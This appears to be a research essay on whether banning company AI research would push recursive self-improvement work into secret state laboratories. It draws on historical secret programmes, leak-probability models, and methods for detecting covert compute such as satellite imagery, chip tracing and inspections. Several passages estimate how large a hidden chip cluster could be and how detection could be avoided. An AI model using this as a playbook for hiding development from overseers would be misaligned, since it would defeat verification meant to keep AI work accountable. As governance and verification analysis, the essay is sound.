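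Companies supply much of what Genesis runs on. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 firms, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits. It also reports that the first 278 team awards involved more companies than universities or national laboratories. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-weight models, will provide models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

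The department has one general-purpose research model in development, Genesis-Science-1, but the company Arcee is building it. Arcee AI (2026) says it will obtain the computing power, prepare the data and train the model, while government scientists supply material, set the tasks and check the results. The Department of Energy (2026) plans to publish the model's weights. Arcee's largest earlier model is large, with 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), but Arcee is not among the leading developers.

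So no public American programme trains frontier models on its own, but a classified one could exist. Federal agencies have to publish lists of how they use AI, but Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) note in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* that the rule exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security uses, which is where such a programme would be.

### China

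In China, companies are harder to separate from the state. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, the Communist Party has committees inside large firms, and state funds invest in AI developers. If the government wanted to continue RSI research in secret, it could ask DeepSeek or Alibaba to do it and might never need a laboratory of its own. A ban that applied only to companies would therefore do little to stop the research.

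Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power the companies rent abroad. It is unclear how much of what they own the Chinese government could direct in practice.

State-backed laboratories in China build large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one with 1.75 trillion parameters in 2021, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes a series of open-weight models, and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has trained models with Huawei. But these projects are public, and by 2026 China's leading models came from companies. The evidence about the rest of the state is about using AI, not developing it. Chinese military and police units have adopted DeepSeek's models,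 and Atkinson and O'Bryan found that by 2026 a detector flagged 13% of the text in documents from China's internet regulator as written by AI, up from almost none in 2021. The "stealth state projects" that Mindplex mentions may exist, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they do.

### Keeping up and keeping going

The American figures give a rough idea of how fast a state programme could go. OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. If the other four developers did the same, the five were using about 3 million H100 equivalents for research and training at the end of that year. The Energy Department's own machines would come to 7% of that. They would take 14 or 15 years to do one year of the companies' work if progress is proportional to computing, or nearly four years if it grows with the square root of computing.

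With Amazon's planned government data centres, the share rises to about 46%, and the state would need between one and a half and a little over two years to match a year of company progress. These estimates exclude the companies' growth since 2025 and assume the state can recruit the staff it needs. But the two cases differ greatly, and which one applies depends on whether an agency may rent data centres from a company.

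Even the slow version of the government's research would continue. It would start from the best weights the government could obtain and would have no product deadlines. For Epoch AI's five developers, a four-year delay would mean losing the race, but a secret laboratory with no company moving ahead of it could accept the delay.

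## How long classified research has stayed hidden

A covert laboratory with only the Energy Department's own computers would work so slowly that it would have to stay hidden for roughly four to fifteen years to do one year of the companies' work. Some governments have kept research hidden that long or longer, but others were found out while they were still building.

### Nine secret programmes

The start dates below are approximate, because most secret programmes grow out of earlier work. The sizes are in whatever unit is public.

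| Programme | Began | Size | When the public learned | Who learned first, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (American atomic bomb) | 1942 | About 130,000 workers at its peak | August 1945, from the US government | The Soviet Union, from spies in Britain, in 1941 |
| Biopreparat (Soviet biological weapons) | 1973–74 | More than 30,000 employees at its peak | 1992, from President Yeltsin | Britain, from a defector, in 1989 |
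| National Reconnaissance Office (American spy satellites) | 1961 | Billions of dollars a year | 1971, from a newspaper; officially in 1992 | Unclear |
| F-117 stealth aircraft (United States) | 1978 | 59 aircraft | Rumours from the early 1980s; officially in 1988 | Unclear |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency | 1969 | Three main inventors | 1997, from GCHQ | The United States, an ally, from GCHQ itself |
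| NSA bulk collection of phone records | 2001 | At most 30,000 people, the whole agency | 2006, from a newspaper; documents in 2013 | American journalists, from unnamed sources |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme | About 1981 | Thousands of staff; some estimates exceed 20,000 | 1991, from UN inspectors | The United States, from a defector after the Gulf War |
| Natanz uranium enrichment plant (Iran) | About 2000 | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2002, from an exiled opposition group | Possibly American intelligence |
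| Fordow uranium enrichment plant (Iran) | About 2006 | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | 2009, from Western leaders | American, British and French intelligence, some years earlier |

The nine programmes took a median of about ten years to be officially confirmed or fully exposed, and a median of about five years to be first reported publicly. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long secrets usually last. The sample can only include programmes that came out, and adding those still hidden would probably raise both figures. Some projects that leaked within months and were then forgotten may also be missing, and adding those would lower the figures.

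### Rivals often learn first

Stalin knew about the atomic bomb long before most of the American government did. Peter Grace, a guest on the podcast SpyCast (2026), dates Stalin's knowledge to about September 1941, when much of the research was still British and the US Army had not yet taken over the American part. Harry Truman did not get a full briefing until April 1945, after he had become president. Soviet spies in London sent the first reports, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later passed on details of the bomb's design from inside Los Alamos. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin in a letter that they were probably working on a weapon.

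The Americans knew much less about the Soviet bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date for it, and Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American aircraft detected the fallout within days, which revealed how far the programme had advanced.

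Rival governments also learned about Biopreparat before the public did. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments raised his account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the public heard little about it until Boris Yeltsin admitted to the weapons work in 1992. Western intelligence services watched the tunnels at Fordow for several years before President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced the site in September 2009. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about it a few days earlier, apparently because it realised the site had been discovered.

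A government that discovers a rival's secret has a reason to keep it, since publishing it might reveal the source. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, gives Pakistan as an example. American intelligence understood the country's progress towards a bomb well, but it wanted to protect its sources on A. Q. Khan, the engineer who traded in nuclear technology, and this complicated early public discussion.

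Leaks to foreign intelligence services strengthen the displacement argument in one respect. A laboratory whose methods leak loses the lead that, in Bostrom's argument, would give it time to be careful, but outside engineers still can't help it because they know nothing about its work.

Closed states may keep secrets better than open ones. Soviet spies were reporting on the atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project had its name. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, hid the details of its weapons work from Western governments for about fifteen years, although the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk had made the Americans suspicious. Two cases are weak evidence, but if they are typical, the United States would find it harder to hide a recursive self-improvement (RSI) programme from China than China would to hide one from the United States.

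### Existence leaks before content

In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing aircraft that radar could barely detect. Magazines were soon writing about a secret stealth fighter, and in 1986 a model company began selling a plastic kit of it. The kit had smooth curves, but the real F-117, which the Air Force was flying at night from a base in Nevada, was made of flat panels. The public learned this in November 1988, when the Pentagon released one blurred photograph. Lockheed's engineers had designed the aircraft with the help of equations that were never secret. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published them in 1962.

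The US government didn't admit that the National Reconnaissance Office existed until 1992, although the New York Times had named it in 1971 and a Senate committee had printed its name by mistake in 1973. The first pictures from its early satellites were released only in 1995. In 1994 senators complained that the office was building a headquarters in the Virginia suburbs for more than $300 million, using a defence contractor's name as cover. The buildings were visible from the road, but few people knew what they were for.

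USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans. Officials would neither confirm nor deny it, lawsuits stalled because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the agency had their records, and public debate faded. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists the court order that compelled a phone company to hand over its records. That disclosure led the government to confirm the programme and Congress to end bulk collection in its existing form two years later.

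Much of a programme can stay secret even when the programme itself is famous. Around 2000 Iran began an organised effort to build nuclear weapons, the Amad Plan, and in 2018 Israeli agents stole its archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Albright and Burkhard's *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* lists 20 main sites. Western intelligence and the IAEA had known nothing about nine of them. They knew that three others existed but not where, and they knew the location and some of the activities of seven more. Two tunnel complexes had been visible in commercial satellite images, but nobody outside Iran knew that they belonged to a weapons programme. One of these was Fordow, whose existence had been public since 2009, but only the archive revealed that Iran had started it to make uranium for bombs.

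Intelligence agencies had been watching Iran as closely as almost any country, yet without one burglary, half the main sites of this programme might still be unknown. In November 2025 the IAEA knew that another Iranian enrichment plant existed but still did not know its exact location, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

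A covert programme therefore tends to become a classified one, with its existence known but its work still secret. These cases suggest that if an American agency set up a hidden RSI laboratory, the laboratory's name might well reach the newspapers within a decade. Its experiments, including those that went wrong, could stay secret for much longer.

### Small teams and large buildings

The smallest programme in the table was hidden from the public for longer than almost any other. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, began working out how two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, which most codebreakers thought impossible. He showed that it was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a practical method in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ told its American counterpart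 about the idea but made little use of it, and kept the work secret from the public until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

By then public-key cryptography was protecting payments on the internet, because academics had discovered it independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea, and a method much like Williamson's, in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a version of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ kept its part in the discovery secret for 28 years, but academics made the same discovery after about seven. Similarly, a secret AI laboratory might never reveal that it had found a better training method, and other researchers might find the same method within a few years if the law still allowed them to look for it.

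Small projects are hard to find because they give observers little to notice. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made this point about hidden stores of nuclear weapons and material. A store needs few people and little activity, so there are few messages to intercept. Radiation detectors work only within about 100 metres. The surest way to find a store is to hear about it from someone who knows. By contrast, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz needed underground halls the size of several football pitches, and the digging could be seen by satellite.

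A large programme can still go undetected if analysts are looking for the wrong thing. Iraq employed thousands of people on its bomb. Much of the effort went into electromagnetic separation, a wasteful way of enriching uranium that the Americans had used in the Second World War, then abandoned and largely declassified. Western agencies were mainly watching for centrifuges. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha to check the material that Iraq had declared, while secret work went on in nearby buildings. The American target list contained two nuclear sites at the start of the Gulf War in January 1991, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

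AI research has features of both kinds. A group as small as Ellis, Cocks and Williamson can find a better algorithm without special equipment, but training a large model with it takes a data centre full of chips.

### The Pentagon's own estimate

The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on technology, published a report on how well classification worked. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, which was not made up of critics of military research. Its members included Edward Teller, who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, and Alexander Flax, who had run the National Reconnaissance Office until 1969.

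The task force concluded that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it was more reasonable to assume others would know it in as little as one, through independent discovery, spying or other means. In a later passage, the members guessed that tightly controlled information might stay secret for five years on average, but they advised the Pentagon not to rely on more than one year for anything vital. They also thought that secrecy had never protected the most important discoveries, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work. Once people know that something is possible, a competent group can usually work out how to do it. Britain and China had both built hydrogen bombs without much delay, despite great American and Soviet efforts to keep the technique secret.

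These numbers are the judgement of experienced people, and the report doesn't include data on how long individual secrets lasted. Flax's former agency was nine years old and had not yet appeared in a newspaper. The estimate was about technical information reaching an enemy, so it is consistent with an agency's name staying hidden from the public for longer, but the example shows how much depends on what the secret is and whom it has to be kept from. The estimate is also about an open society. One member recalled the physicist Niels Bohr's view that secrecy works well for a closed society and much less well for an open one.

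The task force thought classification was most useful late in development, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and least useful for basic research. In AI, the nearest equivalents to those drawings and techniques are probably the training code, the data and the many small adjustments that make a large run succeed. Model weights are more exposed than any drawing because they are so quick to copy. If the one-to-five-year estimate holds for an American AI programme, China would have the programme's main methods before a slow laboratory had finished its first few years of work.

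### How well intelligence agencies have judged nuclear programmes

Several researchers have checked old intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes against what later came to light. The results differ widely.

*Misestimation* (2014), a study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount listed on the Wilson Center's *Alexander H Montgomery* page, began as a 2006 conference paper, *Misunderestimation*. It covered 16 of the 25 states that historians think have tried to build nuclear weapons. The main finding was that the United States had overestimated nuclear programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, chiefly because existing policy influenced the analysis. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that in 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s.

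Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist writing for Good Authority, came to nearly the opposite conclusion after several years in the archives. He compared Cold War estimates by the American, British, West German and East German services. By his calculation, the Americans and British were right well over 90% of the time, while the two German services were wrong in half their estimates. He found that mistaken agencies usually underestimated a country's progress, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

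Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Montgomery gave one verdict per country, so a few dramatic mistakes can produce a bad one. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, so a service can build up a high score by correctly reporting, year after year, that the same country has no bomb. New evidence can also change a verdict. One of Montgomery's nine overestimates was North Korea. American officials had claimed in 2002 that it had a secret uranium enrichment programme, and in 2010 Montgomery thought the claim dubious. That November, North Korea showed the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, which made the claim much more plausible.

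Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, looked at a narrower question, whether American analysts could tell which countries intended to seek nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of about 200 assessments from 1957 to 1966 were correct. That sounds impressive, but most countries don't want a bomb, so an analyst who always answered "no" would also have scored quite well. The counts in Miller's online appendix allow a comparison:

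| Period | Assessments | Analysts correct | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 49% | 58% |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 87% | 64% |

In the late 1950s the analysts did worse than this simple rule, mostly because they expected countries such as Sweden and West Germany to go nuclear. In the 1960s they did much better than the rule, and Miller thinks they had learned from their mistakes. Spy satellites don't seem to explain the improvement. The early ones photographed different countries from those where the estimates improved, and a picture of a reactor doesn't reveal what a government means to do with it, just as a picture of a data centre wouldn't.

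These scores don't show how many programmes the agencies missed altogether. Studies of this kind start from data on "all known nuclear weapons programs" (Kaplow and Gartzke 2016, *Predicting Proliferation*). If a country hid a programme and later abandoned it without anyone finding out, it would be missing from Montgomery's list of 25. In the other two studies, an analyst who had reported that the country was doing nothing would be marked correct. Undiscovered programmes therefore make intelligence agencies look better than they are. Among the misses that have come to light, Sokolski lists the early construction of a reactor in Syria and South Africa's preparation of a nuclear test site in 1977.

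Bollfrass found that analysts judged large, complex programmes less accurately than small ones. A large programme can be easier to notice and still be harder to understand. He also found that estimates improved where the IAEA had stricter inspection rights, even if inspectors only checked the accounts of open sites. Weak inspections can miss a great deal, as they did in Iraq.

Knowing about a programme may not be enough to stop it. Sokolski's project had more than 50 officials, intelligence officers and academics study eight cases, including India, Israel and Libya. When the United States failed to act against a programme, it was usually because policymakers had other priorities or thought nothing would work, and rarely because they lacked timely intelligence. A president who learned that China was running a secret RSI programme could likewise decide not to act because he needed Chinese help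 with something else, or could use the discovery as a reason to speed up his own programme.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how likely insiders are to expose a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would have needed too many people to last. If *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in any one year, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

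*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ)).

If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of talking in a given year, the chance that they all keep quiet that year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes treats this last figure as the expected number of exposures a year, multiplies it by the number of years, and uses the standard formula for rare, independent events to get the chance of at least one exposure over the whole period.

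He estimated *p* from three scandals: the NSA's surveillance of internet users; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic methods. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated *p* from that. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million per person per year for the NSA to 245 in a million for the FBI.

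A project the size of the Manhattan Project would involve roughly 130,000 people over three years. A much smaller one might involve 200 people over ten years, which is roughly the number of contributors DeepSeek listed on its R1 paper. With the lowest *p*, the chance that at least one of the 130,000 people exposes the secret in a given year is about 41%. Over three years, that gives 1.24 expected exposures and a 71% chance of at least one.

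| Programme | Lowest *p* | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 people for 3 years | 71% | 95% |
| 200 people for 10 years | 0.8% | 38% |

Grimes published a *Correction* five weeks later. The original formula holds only if the number of insiders stays constant, as it does in both examples. If insiders die or leave, the yearly risks have to be added up over time. The original paper skipped that step and so produced curves in which the chance that a secret had already come out fell as insiders died, which is impossible.

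Even after the correction, the formula caps the expected number of exposures at one a year, however many people know the secret. Under the formula, a secret shared by the whole population of the United States would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. If each person's risk added to the total instead, the 71% in the table would become 80%, but the figure for 200 people would hardly change, so this flaw matters little for a small laboratory.

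A much larger problem is that *p* comes only from secrets that got out. Suppose 100 covert laboratories each had 200 people, and the lowest *p* was correct for all of them. Over ten years, about one would be exposed. A researcher who knew only about that one, and assumed as Grimes did that its chance of exposure had been 50%, would calculate a *p* nearly ninety times too high. Grimes admits that using exposed cases may bias his estimate upwards, but he thinks he has more than made up for it by counting too many insiders, such as all 30,000 NSA employees, which lowers *p*. That may be right for the NSA, but overcounting insiders can't correct for secrets that nobody has ever heard of. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses the same lowest value without a new estimate.

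The three scandals are also unlike most weapons research. Each involved conduct that an insider might find shameful, and in each the person who exposed it thought it was wrong. The Tuskegee study wasn't even properly secret, since its doctors published results in medical journals for decades. Engineers who believe they are protecting their country have much less reason to talk. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages throughout the Second World War, with a staff of about 9,000 by the end, and the secret stayed out of popular books in English until 1974. With the highest *p*, the chance of keeping quiet for those 29 years after the war would have been practically zero. With the lowest it would have been about one in three. (The Soviet Union had learned about the work during the war, from a spy on the staff.)

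Whether the Manhattan Project fits the formula depends on what counts as exposure. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper described a secret city in New Mexico under a scientist named Oppenheimer, but its writer could only guess at the city's purpose. By then the Soviet Union had found out about the bomb, but the wider public had not. Most of the project's 130,000 workers didn't know what they were making. If 5,000 did, the lowest *p* gives only a 6% chance of exposure in three years.

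A secret AI laboratory of 200 people would therefore probably stay hidden for ten years at either value of *p*, if leaks by its own staff were the only danger. The true risk could lie outside this range. Researchers who believed their work might kill everyone would have a far stronger motive to talk than a forensic scientist at the FBI, but the laboratory could let AI do more of the work so that fewer people knew enough to be frightened. Grimes also leaves out discovery by outsiders, who may be more likely than staff to expose a laboratory that needs tens of thousands of chips.

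## Whether a secret AI programme could be detected

How easily outsiders could find a secret AI laboratory depends mostly on how many chips it uses. The number ranges from a handful for some research on algorithms to a whole data centre for training a leading model.

### What outsiders could notice

The companies' data centres show how much outsiders can learn about a large site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100 chips. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI uses satellite images, the cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, runs on 237 megawatts (MW) and cost $9 billion. Epoch is much less sure who uses the site, and lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user.

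Advanced chips can be traced through their sales because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all of them, three firms supply their high-speed memory, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments can also follow individual shipments. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that American authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, to build cases against smugglers.

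Missing researchers are another possible sign of a secret programme. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them secretly. Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that physicists had stopped publishing, but AI companies already publish little, so a similar silence now would be weaker evidence of a secret programme. A company ban would also make thousands of researchers change jobs at about the same time, mostly for reasons unrelated to secret work, and a few hundred who joined an intelligence agency might not stand out.

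Finally, a government might reveal a secret programme by doing something that known AI systems can't. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests testing models for improvements that the permitted computing and methods can't explain. But testers need access to the model, which a secret programme wouldn't give them. Researchers are also bad at predicting what a given amount of computing will produce, so a surprising result would only be a reason to investigate.

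### Eight chips or a hundred thousand

An earlier study by Peter Barnett, which Scher summarises, looked at how much computing power developers used to develop the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less than eight H100 equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations in total. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, eight chips would complete 10²¹ operations in about a day and a half. MIRI's draft agreement would exempt an experiment that small from monitoring.

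Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. That is 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, so:

- 8 chips draw about 10 kW, as much as eight or nine average American homes.
- 100,000 chips draw about 130,000 kW, as much as roughly 108,000 homes.

A utility would probably pay no attention to the first load but would have to plan for the second years in advance. Scher calls a cluster of eight chips "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

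Barnett's count doesn't show that a laboratory with eight chips could do half of the companies' research, because it gives every innovation the same weight and covers ideas that had already been shown to work in a large model. Engineers at the companies report that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in big ones. Scher also cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of the training run. A tiny laboratory would therefore collect many promising ideas without knowing which of them would work in large models. Testing them would require more chips, which would make the laboratory easier to detect.

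Scher would try to catch secret projects when they train models on large clusters. If inspectors monitored all the large clusters, they could check the code of each training run for new methods that might have come from forbidden research. This would stop a small secret group from testing its ideas in someone else's data centre. It wouldn't stop a group with its own large unmonitored cluster, which a state laboratory could legally have if the ban covered only companies.

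### How much could stay hidden

Researchers have mostly estimated how large a hidden site or stock of chips could be, rather than the chance of finding one.

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. Their figure rests on one program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, drawing 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than anyone has published. But the sites in the sample were not secret. Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out a government hiding sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100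 equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult.

False alarms are also a problem. The United States has around six million commercial buildings, so a detection program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would leave analysts with 6,000 to rule out by other means. Even correctly identifying a data centre would be weak evidence of a secret AI programme, because nearly all large data centres do ordinary work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

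The signal the satellite picks up is closely tied to power, so a hidden 10 MW site will hold more computing as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100 equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. If Google keeps its present chips there, the new ones will add 705,000 H100 equivalents while using only 158 MW. With such chips, a 10 MW site would hold about 45,000 H100 equivalents instead of 10,000.

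Better algorithms also make detection harder. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. That range is too wide to plan a detection system around a fixed number of chips.

Investigators could also count chips instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving about a million unaccounted for, or 5% of the total. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.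 The bound is generous because it counts every missing chip as part of one secret programme. But it could be too low if a known owner were secretly using its chips for such a programme, and knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had located sites containing only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites.

The lowest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. According to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, the project estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", if it began a year before the deal and acted competently. That would be between 20,000 and 280,000 of the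 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted. The top of the range is more computing power than the Energy Department's machines have in total. In the scenario the deal comes later, when there are many more chips, and the project's median estimate for the secret programme is 1.5 million H100 equivalents before allowing for the chance of detection.

According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the project also calculated that a secret programme with 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Both numbers come from a model, and the project says its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. The model also assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently and that a joint inspection system exists, neither of which would be true of a company ban.

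Chip smuggling offers a real-world check on the AI Futures Project's range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing and about 3% of Epoch's world total, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing appears in neither. Export controls are much weaker than a treaty with inspectors, and many of the smuggled chips are probably used for ordinary commercial work in data centres that anyone can see. Still, smugglers got hundreds of thousands of chips past the American controls, which makes it hard to be confident that a treaty's inspectors would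 account for 98.5% of the world's AI chips.

### Scher's methods for finding covert projects

Scher lists 28 methods that could help governments check that others were keeping to a ban on AI research. Eight are for detecting covert projects. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective of these, and both already exist.

The model for rewarding whistleblowers is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would add anonymous channels and an offer of asylum that covers the whistleblower's family. Rewards are harder to arrange for exposing a secret state laboratory than a fraudulent bank, because there is no fine to pay them from and some government would have to fund them. An American state laboratory might also be legal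 under a ban that applied only to companies, and an employee who told a newspaper about it would probably be breaking the law.

Intelligence agencies could watch people and organisations they already suspect by intercepting messages, recruiting sources, and checking financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. They could also search for unknown projects, as they have for secret weapons programmes. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side monitor the other with satellites and similar means, and forbade interfering with this monitoring. There is less to observe in AI research, because only the chips and data centres have much of a physical presence.

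Intelligence agencies can also report a secret programme that does not exist. Scher's source on methods for finding covert weapons programmes is a 2004 British inquiry, which the government set up after troops in Iraq failed to find the weapons that intelligence had led it to expect. A false report that a rival was secretly working on RSI could persuade a government to start its own programme, just as false reports about American germ weapons may have encouraged Soviet officials to continue their germ weapons programme.

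International inspectors could interview researchers and officials. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but a researcher may not report a violation in front of that government. In early 2003 many Iraqi scientists would speak to UN inspectors only with an official or a tape recorder in the room.

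Inspectors could also search buildings, files and computers. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search of the right office might find a great deal. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention is again a precedent. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't legally refuse. No member has ever demanded one, so the right doesn't deter much. Governments may be unwilling to accuse one another formally or to invite the same treatment in return.

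The other three methods for finding or preventing covert projects are weaker:

- **Orders from the top.** Leaders could announce that secret AI research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. In 1973 the director of the CIA, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal authority. The order brought out many abuses, but not the shellfish toxin in the agency's storeroom.
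- **Lie detectors.** The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for their staff. The National Research Council's 2003 review didn't find them reliable for screening. In its example of 10,000 employees including ten spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also accuse about 1,600 innocent people.
- **Sting operations.** Police use them against drug dealers and people trying to buy weapons materials. They could catch someone recruiting researchers or renting chips for an illegal project, but a state agency that uses its own staff and its own computers has no need to deal with strangers.

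Most of these methods need the consent of the country under suspicion. Barnett points out that states may bar inspectors from military data centres or classified research programmes, and that this causes trouble even if there is nothing to find, because rivals can't confirm that. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same difficulty with secret nuclear sites. It relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting another of the agency's practices by checking the design of declared buildings for rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

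Close inspection could also help secret programmes, because inspectors who understand the research well enough to police it could take what they learn back to their own governments. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposed stationing Chinese and American researchers in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

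Scher remains unsure how easily countries could verify a ban on research. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they think states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology. The views differ partly because they concern different problems, since it is easier to confirm what a known data centre is doing than to confirm that no unknown one exists. How much doubt to accept is also a political choice. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. As War on the Rocks observes, neither number came from a technical expert. The two countries agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

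### Why the 1–10% estimate doesn't apply to a company ban

A law can also reduce the number of projects to find. Scher expects that if an international agreement made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level, because people mostly obey the law, investors would leave, and the work would carry a stigma. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

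This range assumes a general agreement, so it does not give a reliable value of *s*, the share of today's effort that continues in secret, for calculating whether a company ban backfires. Using it would imply that secret work must be 10 to 100 times as dangerous as company work for the ban to do harm. Under a company ban, researchers at a state laboratory would be breaking no law, the government would provide the money instead of investors, and the laboratory could recruit people the ban had put out of work. With Amazon's planned government data centres, it could have nearly half as much computing as the leading developers were using for research and training at the end of 2025, and criminal law would not reduce that.

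### Automated research

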